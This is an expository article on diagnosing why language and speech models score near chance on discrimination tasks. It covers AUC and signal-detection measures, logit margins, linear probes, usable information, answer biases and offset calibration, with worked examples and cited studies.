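# Why a model scores near chance on a discrimination task: four internal explanations and the tests that separate them

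## Discrimination tasks, chance scores and the path from input to answer

A discrimination task asks which of two or a few classes an input belongs to. A cashier performs one when sorting banknotes into genuine and forged. A language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word) performs one when its prompt contains an argument and asks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The target distinction is the difference the task asks about, such as genuine against forged or valid against invalid. Researchers use these tasks to find out what a model can tell apart, and some models do no better than random guessing. Such a model may never have learned the distinction, or the distinction may be present inside the model but get lost before it produces an answer. Telling these cases apart requires a few measures and a rough picture of how a model turns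 a prompt into an answer.

### Accuracy and chance

Accuracy is the share of inputs that get the right answer. If a pile holds 50 genuine and 50 forged notes, a cashier who flips a coin for each note gets about 50 right, and a cashier who accepts every note gets exactly 50 right. Chance is therefore 50% with two classes of equal size, and 25% with four. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) tested speech models on recordings from four emotion classes of nearly equal size. One system scored 27.9%, which is slightly above chance for four classes but would be far below chance for two.

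When the classes are unequal in size, chance accuracy depends on how one guesses. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether a person or an AI had written a text. One of the test sets held 300 German chat messages, 239 from AI systems and 61 from students. On that set, answering "AI" every time gives 79.7%, flipping a coin gives 50%, and guessing "AI" at random four times in five gives about 68%. An accuracy of 75% may therefore not show any ability to discriminate. The usual remedy is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies within each class. All three ways of guessing then give 50%.

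### Ranking and threshold

Accuracy measures only decisions, but a decision is usually based on a more graded judgement. Suppose the cashier scores each note from 1 to 10 for how genuine it looks and accepts those above a cut-off. Four genuine notes get 10, 9, 8 and 6, and four forged ones get 7, 5, 4 and 3. She is good at telling them apart, because the genuine note scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a genuine and a forged note. The exception is the genuine note that got 6 paired with the forged note that got 7.

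That share, 15/16 or 0.94, is the AUC (short for "area under the curve", after the graph from which statisticians first computed it). It is the probability that a random item of one class scores above a random item of the other, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means none. The AUC stays the same wherever she puts the cut-off, but her accuracy does not:

| She accepts notes scoring above | Genuine notes right | Forged notes right | Accuracy |
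|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% |
| 5.5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 87.5% |
| 7.5 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 50% |

With the cut-off at 2 she accepts everything, and her accuracy is exactly that of a cashier who never looks at the notes.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe observers who must decide whether a signal is present, has a name for each half of this. Sensitivity, written d', measures how far apart the two classes lie on the scale of evidence, in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the classes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

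d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

H is the hit rate, here the share of genuine notes she accepts, and FA is the false-alarm rate, the share of forged notes she accepts. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A positive c means she is reluctant to accept notes.

A cashier who accepts 84% of genuine notes and 16% of forged ones has a d' of 2 and a c of 0, and she is right 84% of the time on a balanced pile. If her eyesight stays the same but her cut-off drops by two units of spread, she accepts 99.9% of genuine notes and 84% of forged ones. Her d' is still 2, but her c is −2 and her accuracy falls to 58%. If the cut-off drops five units from where it began, she would reject about 0.02 forgeries on average in a balanced pile of 1,200 notes, so she will almost certainly score exactly 50%.

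When H and FA are both 1, the formulas can't be applied directly because z is infinite. A common repair adds half an item to each count and one to each total. For the eight notes above, this makes both rates 0.9, giving a d' of 0. The accept-or-reject decisions alone therefore cannot distinguish this cashier from one with her eyes shut, but her scores can. If the evidence for the two classes follows bell curves of equal width, d' equals √2 × z(AUC), the conversion that Laubrock uses, and an AUC of 15/16 gives a d' of about 2.2.

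Real models show the same split between ordering and decision. On a benchmark that tests whether a model knows when to call an external tool, Dong and colleagues found two models with nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) reports a more lopsided case in Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's truth scores for candidate answers to arithmetic questions had an AUC of 0.985, yet at the default cut-off of 0.5 it got only 88 of 200 menus of candidates entirely right. This measure is strict, because a single error makes the whole menu count as wrong. But Jev accepted more than one candidate on 55 of the menus, which suggests that the cut-off was at least part of the problem.

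An AUC well below 0.5 differs from a chance score because the ratings carry real information about authorship, but with the sign reversed. In pilot work on the German chat messages, Laubrock had commercial models rate their confidence in their judgements. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the prompt, so they ranked the messages in roughly the reverse of the correct order. A bias towards "human" cannot cause this, because it shifts the ratings of all messages equally and leaves their order unchanged.

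### From prompt to answer

A language model has something like the cashier's private score, and unlike hers, anyone with access to the model's internals can read it off.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every token position, and it computes part of that addition with attention, which uses only the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers, so a prompt of 200 tokens would produce 6,400 hidden states, each with 4,096 numbers.

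Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. The order of the prompt therefore matters. If the question comes after the text, it cannot influence the hidden states over the text. Information in those states must reach the last position through attention, either directly or through the question's tokens.

The model computes its answer from h, the hidden state vector at the last position after the final layer and a last rescaling step that doesn't affect the argument. The output head is a table of numbers, W, with one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row with h, number by number, and adding the products gives that token's logit, or raw score. In the simplest mode of generation, the model emits the token with the highest logit. Peng and Nuchged treat the emitted token, the logits of the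 answer options and the hidden state behind them as three views of one event. This is useful because any two of them can give different indications of how much the model has worked out.

For a task with two answers, say YES and NO, only the difference between two logits matters. That difference is the margin:

m = u · h

Here u is the output-head row for YES minus the row for NO. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) define it this way in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* and point out that, if the model may choose only between these two tokens, it answers YES when m is positive and NO when m is negative. In free generation, the model can emit a third token, in which case the sign of m does not give the answer.

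As a small example, suppose h has three numbers instead of thousands and equals (2, −1, 0.5), the YES row is (1, 0, 2), and the NO row is (0.5, 1, 0). The YES logit is then 3 and the NO logit is 0, so the margin is 3. The ratio of the two probabilities is the exponential of the margin, so YES is about e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as NO.

The margin corresponds to the cashier's score, with the cut-off fixed at zero. Villuri and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 items, each a set of premises with a candidate conclusion. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES to all 1,200 because every margin was above zero, so it scored exactly 50%. Yet its margins had an AUC of 0.887, which means that a random valid item had a higher margin than a random invalid one about 89 times in 100. This AUC converts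 to a d' of 1.71, close to the 1.72 that they measured directly along the direction u. As with the cashier whose cut-off was 2, accuracy alone doesn't show that valid items tended to score higher.

### What each step can lose

Information theory limits what can happen along this path. Entropy measures uncertainty, and a label with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes mutual information as the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Answers that are always right carry the full bit about the label. Answers that are right 84% of the time in both classes carry about 0.37 bits, and answers that are always YES carry none. Answers that are always wrong also carry the full bit, since anyone who knows they are reversed can flip them to recover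 the label.

The data-processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot add information about where it came from. Write I(label; x) for the mutual information between the label and some stage x. Then

I(label; input) ≥ I(label; hidden state) ≥ I(label; margin) ≥ I(label; answer)

The model computes each stage only from the one before it, so it can lose information about the label at any stage, and later stages cannot recover it.

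In the toy case, replacing h with (4, 0, 0.5) leaves the margin at 3, because the two vectors differ only in a direction orthogonal to u. If valid and invalid items differed only in that direction, the hidden state would separate them perfectly, but their margins would be identical. Converting the margin to an answer discards more information, since margins of 3 and 0.1 both produce YES.

The chain holds when the stage is the final hidden state at the last position, or all the hidden states of an earlier layer taken together. It does not hold for a single position in a middle layer, which may contain less information about the label than the final state does, because later layers can still bring in information from other positions in the prompt. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, similarly warn that a brain region under study may not lie on every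 path from input to output.

Shannon's measure also does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. The wording of an argument determines whether it is valid, so the input contains the full bit even for a reader who knows no logic. Layers that add no Shannon information can still convert the input into a form from which a simple rule can get the answer. A different quantity, usable information, measures this better.

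The simple rule researchers most often try is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and compares it with a threshold. They fit its weights on labeled inputs, leave the model unchanged, and test the probe on held-out inputs. The margin is also a weighted sum, but its weights come from the output head and its threshold is fixed at zero. A probe can therefore succeed on the same hidden states from which the model answers at chance, so a chance score alone doesn't show whether the distinction was ever present or, if it was, at which step it was lost.

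## The four explanations defined

An actor reads the sentence "The parcel came on Tuesday" twice, once angrily and once neutrally. A speech model receives many such pairs, classifies each recording as angry or neutral, and gets half of the recordings right.

Most speech models have three parts. An encoder turns sound into vectors, a bridge converts those vectors into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model produces the answer. Peng and Nuchged point out that a low score can have several causes. The evidence of emotion may never reach the language model, it may sit in the hidden state without affecting the answer logits, or it may affect those logits but the cut-off between answers is in the wrong place. A bad cut-off is the easiest to detect, so it makes sense to rule it out first. If the model still can't tell the voices apart, four explanations remain.

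The distinction may be *absent*. If the system transcribes the speech before passing it on, both readings become the same five words, and no later step can separate them.

The information may be present but *unlearned*. The language model receives vectors that preserve the voice's pitch and loudness, but it did not learn during training to combine these cues into a representation of anger.

The information may be *unread*. A linear probe can distinguish angry from neutral voices using the hidden state at some middle layer, but changing that part of the hidden state would not change the model's answer.

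The target distinction may instead be *entangled* with a surface feature, which is a different property of the input that may correlate with it. Suppose the angry voices in the training data were mostly loud, and the model came to represent anger and loudness together. If half the angry voices in the test are quiet and half the neutral ones are loud, a model that answers based on loudness is right half the time. Loudness is a plausible example because Peng and Nuchged warn that the overall recording level can be enough to predict the label in recordings of acted emotion.

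### Why Shannon information cannot define "unlearned"

A distinction is absent when the label shares no mutual information with the model's input. This is a good definition, but a parallel one for "unlearned", in which the input carries information about the distinction and the hidden states do not, would fit almost no language model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard language model two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last position.

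Their proof treats the squared distance between the states produced by two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one setting of the weights separates the prompts. In that setting, one attention head makes the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Weights drawn at random therefore have zero probability of producing a collision, and the researchers also prove that gradient descent cannot move the weights into the set where collisions occur. They ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collision.

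If the prompt determines the label, the last hidden state also determines it and carries the full bit of Shannon information about it. This is equally true of an untrained network with random weights, so Shannon information can't distinguish a model that has learned to recognize anger from one that has learned nothing.

Despite the theorem, inputs can collide if the model's numbers are rounded or if two tokens have exactly the same vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that the components of these models merge inputs when the inputs can be arbitrary vectors, and that the models are invertible only for a restricted set of inputs, such as real text. The proof therefore doesn't apply directly to sound, where an encoder may discard a lot of information before the language model receives it.

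The presence of information in the hidden states means little because getting it back out requires a search. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt from the hidden states at every position, working from left to right. At each position they try tokens from the vocabulary, run the model on each, and keep the one that reproduces the observed state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same point more generally, saying that the states fix a single correct answer and the difficulty is in computing it efficiently. The next layer of the model can't run such a search because it has no copy of the whole model.

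### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. One first chooses a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the observer may use, for example all linear probes. Each predictor f takes an input x and returns a probability for every label. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the input is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can achieve:

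H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the true label y. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a value that the family can approach without reaching.) A predictor that gives the truth a probability of 0.5 pays 1 bit, one that gives it 0.8 pays 0.32 bits, and one that gives it 0.2 pays 2.32 bits. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictor sees no input. Usable information is the difference:

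I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

With equal numbers of angry and neutral recordings, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best linear probe gives a probability of 0.8 to the label it predicts for each recording, and 80% of its predictions are correct, the average penalty is 0.72 bits, and the hidden states hold 0.28 bits of linearly usable information. Xu and colleagues require every family to include predictors that ignore the input, so the measure can't fall below zero. If V contains every possible function, the measure equals Shannon's mutual information.

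Under this measure, computation can add information. Suppose pitch and loudness each either rise (+1) or fall (−1) during a sentence, all four combinations are equally common, and a voice is angry exactly when both move in the same direction. The label is then the sign of pitch × loudness. Let V be logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. No weights on pitch and loudness predict the label better than a constant 0.5, so the usable information is 0. If a layer computes the product and adds it to the vector as a third number, logistic regression can predict the correct label with probability arbitrarily close to 1, and the usable information becomes 1 bit. Shannon's measure gives 1 bit both before and after. The gain in usable information doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because that inequality applies to observers with unlimited computing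 power and logistic regression can't multiply its inputs.

The value depends on the family of predictors. On the original two numbers, logistic regression gets 0 bits, but a predictor that can assign one probability above a threshold and another below it gets 0.31 bits by isolating one of the four combinations. A claim that a distinction is or isn't decodable is therefore incomplete without the kind of probe used. A linear family is a natural choice for the last hidden state, because the output head is also linear, but it is a convention for earlier layers, because the layers after them can compute much more than a weighted sum.

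Usable information can also be easier to estimate than Shannon information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of numbers. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently simple family, the error in estimating usable information shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples.

### The exact definitions

Let Y be the label, X what the model receives, h a hidden state at some layer and position, and S a surface feature.

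| Explanation | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Absent | I(Y; X) = 0 |
| Unlearned | I(Y; X) > 0, but at no layer or position is I_V(h→Y) higher than in an untrained network of the same architecture |
| Unread | I_V(h→Y) is higher than in the untrained network somewhere, but changing this information in the hidden state does not change the answer |
| Entangled | I_V(h→Y) is higher than in the untrained network even among inputs with the same value of S, and the answer depends on a part of the state that mixes Y with S, so it follows S when the two conflict |

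The comparison with an untrained network is necessary because random layers also combine their inputs nonlinearly. Some of those combinations will resemble pitch × loudness by chance, and a probe can find them.

The condition about inputs with the same value of S separates entanglement from a simpler failure, in which the model registers S but not the property being tested. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an apple variety in which red apples tend to be ripe. A brain response to color then looks like a response to ripeness, but among apples of one color it carries no information about ripeness. Similarly, a speech model might register only the loudness of a voice. If 80% of the recordings used to fit a probe are either loud and angry or quiet and neutral, the probe will score 80%, but it will fall to 50% among equally loud recordings. Anger is unlearned in this model, although its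 answers follow loudness just as an entangled model's would.

Computing the measure for single items shows the damage. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this pointwise usable information can be negative, which means that the predictor would have done better to ignore the input. A probe that relies on loudness and assigns probability 0.8 to the label that loudness suggests gains 0.68 bits on each recording where that label is right and loses 1.32 bits on each where it is wrong. The average is the 0.28 bits calculated earlier on the recordings used to fit the probe, but −0.32 bits on a test with equal numbers of both kinds.

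### Hard cases

*A label in ciphertext.* Suppose the system encrypts the speech before the language model receives it. Xu and colleagues discuss the equivalent case for text encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. An observer with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so plain text and ciphertext have the same mutual information with any label. For any ordinary language-processing function, though, the usable information in the ciphertext is close to zero. The table would classify the distinction as unlearned, which suggests that more training might help, but no feasible amount would. It is better to report such a distinction as present but out of reach, meaning usable information is near zero for every family anyone could run.

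Whether information is out of reach depends on what the observer has. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) remark in *Use and usability* that one could say an encrypted file represents its contents only for those who have the key and the means to decrypt it. Outside cryptography, we seldom have good reason to believe that no feasible observer could recover the information. If several probes fail on an input, that is evidence about those probes, but it doesn't show that every feasible observer would fail.

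*A distinction lost before the language model.* A tokenizer that converts text to lower case removes the difference between "Polish" and "polish", and transcribing speech removes tone of voice. Whether the distinction then counts as absent depends on whether "the model" means the language model or the full system. In the speech case, the language model never receives tone of voice, but the full system receives it and discards it in the first stage. A diagnosis should state which of the two it is about, because the language model needs a different input, while the full system needs a different encoder or bridge.

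Speech converted to text tokens can still carry information about tone of voice. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) examines a bridge that selects tokens for each recording, and compares emotion probes before and after it. The most common emotion made up 23.7% of the recordings. Probes reached 57.6% on averaged states from Whisper, the speech-recognition model used as the encoder, and 66.8% on averaged vectors from the bridge. A probe that received only counts of the selected tokens reached 63.3%, although those tokens almost never included words naming an emotion. The higher score after the bridge fits the idea that processing can make information easier to use, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. Averaging the Whisper states discards their order, which the bridge may have used before its own vectors were averaged.

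*A distinction at the wrong position.* The model may work out that a voice is angry at the token positions of the recording, but this affects the answer only if attention carries the result to the last position. At each layer, the last position can draw only on what the previous layer produced at other positions, so a distinction that first appears at the recording's positions in the final layer cannot reach it. A probe on the recording's positions would then succeed, while a probe on the last position might fail. The distinction is unread because the model computed it but the answer does not depend on it. Someone who probed only the last position would call it unlearned and might retrain the model to compute something it already computes. Baker and colleagues describe the same situation in brains, where information that has no way to influence another area is not usable there, however well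 it is formatted.

### When more than one explanation holds

Absence rules out the other three explanations for any one set of recordings, but a test set can include recordings with different explanations. For example, background noise may have erased the tone of voice from some recordings, while in the clean ones the distinction is present but unread.

A distinction cannot be both unlearned and unread if the same family of probes is used to test for both. But suppose linear probes do no better on the model than on an untrained network, while small neural networks used as probes do much better on the model. The distinction is then unlearned by the linear standard and may be unread by the neural network standard. Two researchers who each report one of these verdicts will seem to disagree, even though neither is wrong.

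The unread and entangled explanations can both be true of the same model. One direction in the hidden state may encode anger separately from loudness but have no effect on the answer. The output head may instead read a direction that mixes the two, so the answers follow loudness.

### Represented and used

Neuroscientists had to distinguish unread information from used information before interpretability researchers did. Since the early 2000s they have trained classifiers on brain scans to predict what a person is looking at, and many took success as evidence of what the brain represents. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls this inference the decoder's dictum and argues that it is false. A linear classifier exploits any difference between conditions, including differences the brain doesn't use. For example, the paper cites work in which motion was easier to decode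 from the primary visual cortex than from area MT, even though MT is the region specialized for motion.

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, looked for decodable information that also predicts behavior. They analyzed brain scans of people viewing pictures of objects. At each brain location they trained a classifier, for example to separate living things from other objects, and measured how far each picture lay from the classifier's boundary. They then tested whether other people were faster to categorize pictures further from the boundary. In one experiment, 11,745 locations carried decodable information about whether an object was animate, and distance from the boundary predicted reaction times for the animate objects at 6,410 locations. For distinguishing humans from animals, 4,863 locations carried decodable information,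 but distance predicted reaction times at none of them.

This is evidence that decodable information need not be in a form that guides decisions. But where the information does correlate with behavior, the correlation doesn't establish that the brain uses it. Grootswagers and colleagues say that their method does not imply a causal link. Ritchie and colleagues had already objected that information in one region can correlate with behavior merely because it correlates with the information the brain does use.

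In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extend this history to artificial networks. One of their principles separates information that is merely represented, meaning all that a decoder could extract, from information that later computation uses. They cite Grootswagers and colleagues for brains, and for language models they cite findings that models encode linguistic properties their training task did not require. They advise researchers to remove or change the information and check whether later states or behavior change as expected. This is a position paper with no new experiment, so its support comes from the studies it collects.

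Researchers disagree about what "represented" means. Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that a pattern of neural activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behavior. Ritchie and colleagues likewise require a representation to play a functional role based on the information it carries. On such a view, an anger signal that no other part of the system uses does not represent anger, and "represented but unused" is close to a contradiction. Many machine-learning researchers use the word more broadly. Baker and colleagues describe a common usage in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, and a stricter one that also requires the information to be useful or in a usable format. They do not choose between these and the view that requires actual use, and they say their own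 group may not agree on a single concept.

Both usages have drawbacks. The permissive usage, combined with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, implies that an untrained language model represents every property that its prompt determines. Under the strict usage, nobody can call a signal a representation until an experiment shows that something depends on it. The terms "decodable" and "used" avoid the dispute because each names a result that a researcher can obtain without settling what a representation is.

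## Checking that the model is really at chance

A model can score near 50% even when it can tell the classes apart. The test may have too few items to distinguish weak ability from guessing, or the model's margins may separate the classes well while its answers do not. Both possibilities are easy to check, and neither requires any of the four explanations.

### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent items as

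SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% interval as p ± 1.96 × SE. At 50% accuracy, the interval is about ±14 points with 48 items and ±2.8 points with 1,200. A model with a true accuracy of 60% gets about 29 of 48 items right on average, which is well within the range that guessing produces.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference between two models. If one puts a fixed 50% in place of the second model, it simplifies to

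n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ²

Here δ is the gap from chance to be detected, and 0.25 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong score at 50%. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% probability of detecting the gap if it exists. Detecting a true accuracy of 60% takes about 196 items, and detecting 51% takes about 19,600. No test can establish that a model is exactly at chance, so a report should include the confidence interval and the accuracies it rules out.

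These figures assume that the items are independent. However, a model's answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test, which is equivalent to having a ninth as many items.

The formula is also unreliable for small sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that its intervals are too narrow and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The choice hardly matters near 50%, where with 48 items Wilson gives ±13.6 points and the simple formula gives ±14.1. It matters more for accuracy within a class. If a model gets all 24 valid items right, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, while Wilson's runs from 86% to 100%.

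A model that scores exactly 50% on a large balanced set may be giving the same answer to every item. That would always produce exactly 50%, whereas random guessing on 1,200 items gets exactly 600 right only about 2% of the time.

### Faults in the answer

Four output faults can hide a model's ability to discriminate. To find them, one counts the answers separately for each class and looks at the margins.

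| Fault | Answer counts | Margins |
|---|---|---|
| One answer every time | Accuracy near 100% in one class and 0% in the other | AUC well above 0.5, nearly all margins on one side of zero |
| Unparseable replies | Many replies contain neither answer | AUC well above 0.5, margins on both sides of zero |
| Preference for an option position | One letter dominates, and the chosen content changes when the options swap places | The margin between the letters keeps its sign after the swap |
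| Symbols bound the wrong way round | Accuracy far below 50% under at least one assignment of symbols | AUC far below 0.5 under that assignment |

A model that can't discriminate has a margin AUC near 0.5. It may still give the same answer every time, so the counts alone are not enough to identify the first fault.

A model may give the same answer every time, and the favored answer differs between models and prompts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rewording a neutral A/B question in English as a yes/no question made answers equivalent to "no" 31% to 203% more common. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong biases towards "yes" in some models and towards "no" in others. It scores each model by its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" or on those whose correct answer is "no", whichever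 is lower, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

A model that keeps answering NO may prefer the word, or it may require strong evidence before endorsing an action. To separate these explanations, Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise and then whether it was a mistake, so NO opposed using the tool in the first question and supported it in the second. A preference for the word would make models favor tools less in the first question and more in the second, while a high evidence requirement would make them favor tools less in both. In four of the 16 models tested, the reluctance to use tools came almost entirely from a preference for NO. The other twelve were still reluctant after the researchers removed the effect of that preference.

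A model can score near chance because the scoring program can't parse its replies. These programs usually search a reply for an expected word or letter. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that this search failed on 94.1% of the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model's replies to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and on 1.2% of the 9-billion version's. A model that is right in 90% of its readable replies scores 49.5% if 45% of its replies are unreadable and count as wrong.

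A model may favor answers in a particular position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question at the same letter, then compared accuracy across the four letters. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by 56.9 points depending on the letter, and GPT-5.2's varied by 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the variation in most cases, but GPT-5.2's accuracy still varied by 20.8 points in Chinese.

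Asking each question in both orders separates position from content. Suppose the logit for A minus the logit for B is b + e when the right option is A and b − e when it is B, where b is the pull towards A and e is the evidence for the right option. If b is 2 and e is 0.5, the margins are 2.5 and 1.5, so the model picks A both times and is right once. Half the difference between the margins is 0.5, which recovers e. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) uses the same cancellation for yes/no questions. It presents a good and a bad sentence separately and counts the pair as correct if

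log P(Yes | good) + log P(No | bad) > log P(Yes | bad) + log P(No | good)

Rearranged, this says that the good sentence has the higher YES-minus-NO margin. Any constant preference for one word drops out.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, count how many questions flip, meaning that the model chooses different content when the options move. With two options, the model gets each flipping question right in one order and wrong in the other, so a model that flips on every question scores exactly 50%. A model that scores 50% without flipping chooses the same content in both orders and is wrong on half the questions. A surface feature of the options might explain that pattern, but a position preference can't.

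They also prove that a common measure of option bias, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers, equals the flip rate times the unevenness of the answers to flipping questions. Suppose 40 of 100 two-option questions flip, and the model picks A in both orders on 30 of them and B in both orders on 10. The other 60 questions get each letter once, so A gets 60% of all answers and B gets 40%, a standard deviation of 0.1. This equals the flip rate, 0.4, times the standard deviation of the 75/25 split among the flipping questions, 0.25. Correcting for a model's favorite letter mainly reduces the unevenness. Combining the probabilities from an order and its reverse mainly reduces the flips, but partly by making the model choose the same wrong option in both orders.

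A model can have a position preference that didn't cause its chance score. If e is close to zero on every item, even a small b decides all the answers. *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, found the largest letter preferences in models at chance and in base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Worked examples removed most of the preference in the base models, in one case reducing it from 34.5 points to 4.8, but not in the models at chance. Those models may have favored a letter because they had little evidence about the right answer. The test is whether the classes separate after b cancels.

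*The model may bind the symbols the wrong way round.* If A stands for "invalid" and B for "valid", the model must judge the argument and also remember which letter means what. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) called the second skill symbol binding. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found signs that two models judge and bind in separate steps. Probes could predict the winning content just after the last option, but could predict the letter only later, near the point of answering. A model could therefore pick the right content and still give the wrong letter. Reversed binding alone gives a score below chance, but averaging over two opposite letter assignments can bring the score back to about 50%.

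### The model that always answered YES

Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that labeled all 1,200 conclusions valid, is the best-documented case of the first fault. Villuri and colleagues built its test from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, for a total of 600 arguments. Each argument had a valid conclusion and an altered, invalid version of it, called a foil.

A language model wrote these foils under strict rules, and the researchers had them checked independently. Most (527) reversed a claim, 46 replaced one thing with another mentioned in the premises, and 27 swapped parts between the two halves of a conclusion, usually keeping exactly the same words. Foils written by a model might share a recognizable style, so the researchers made 503 more by applying fixed rules, such as negating the main clause or changing "some" to "all". Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to those as well.

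Changing the order of the options made no difference. When the researchers negated the question, which reversed the correct answers, accuracy fell to 38%. The model gave only 40 NO answers, and 32 of them were to foils, where YES was now correct. The model seems to have mostly ignored the negation while still responding slightly to validity.

The margins showed much more than this trace, with an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe on the layer 18 hidden states reached 0.964 on held-out structures. Most of the information the probe could extract had therefore reached the margin, but the cut-off at zero discarded it. The threshold offset, here the mean margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins, was +4.6, and no margin came close to producing a NO.

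To see whether offsets explain accuracy more generally, the researchers tested five models of up to 8 billion parameters with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the offset moved away from zero in either direction (rank correlation −0.93), and it was at chance when the offset was more than about two standard deviations from zero. The AUC of each model's margins varied much less between prompts than its accuracy did. Changing the prompt mostly moved these models' cut-offs and left the ordering of the items largely intact.

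The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which had not been trained to please users, already had an offset of +2.6 toward YES, so its tendency to say YES did not start with that training.

### Correcting the offset

The simplest repair subtracts a constant from every margin. Villuri and colleagues chose the constant on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each of the 30 structures in turn. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. This is close to the best one could expect, because an AUC of 0.887 implies a maximum of about 80% if the margins in each class follow bell curves of equal width. Subtracting the median margin also gave 81.0%. This method needs no labels, but it relies on knowing that half the items are valid.

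The constant should be chosen on separate items. Picking the best cut-off for 48 balanced items using those same items gives pure noise an average score of about 58%, or about 52% with 1,200 items. The AUC doesn't require a cut-off, but it still has sampling error. For a model with no ability, its 95% range is about 0.5 ± 0.17 with 48 balanced items and 0.5 ± 0.03 with 1,200.

Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as subtracting a constant. Four examples moved the offset on 1,120 items from +4.64 to +0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%. The AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly moved the cut-off and taught the model little about logic. People who can't see a model's logits can use the same test, since a large gain from a few examples suggests an offset. This is weaker evidence than the margins, because examples can also clarify the task. Letting the model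 reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any cut-off on the original margins could achieve, which suggests that the reasoning added computation.

Corrections of this kind are older than the dispute over hidden knowledge. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3 favored answers that were common among the examples in its prompt, that appeared near the end of the prompt, or that were common words in general. Its remedy, contextual calibration, replaces the test input with something empty, such as "N/A", and treats the model's response as its bias. For two answers, this amounts to

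corrected margin = margin for the item − margin for "N/A"

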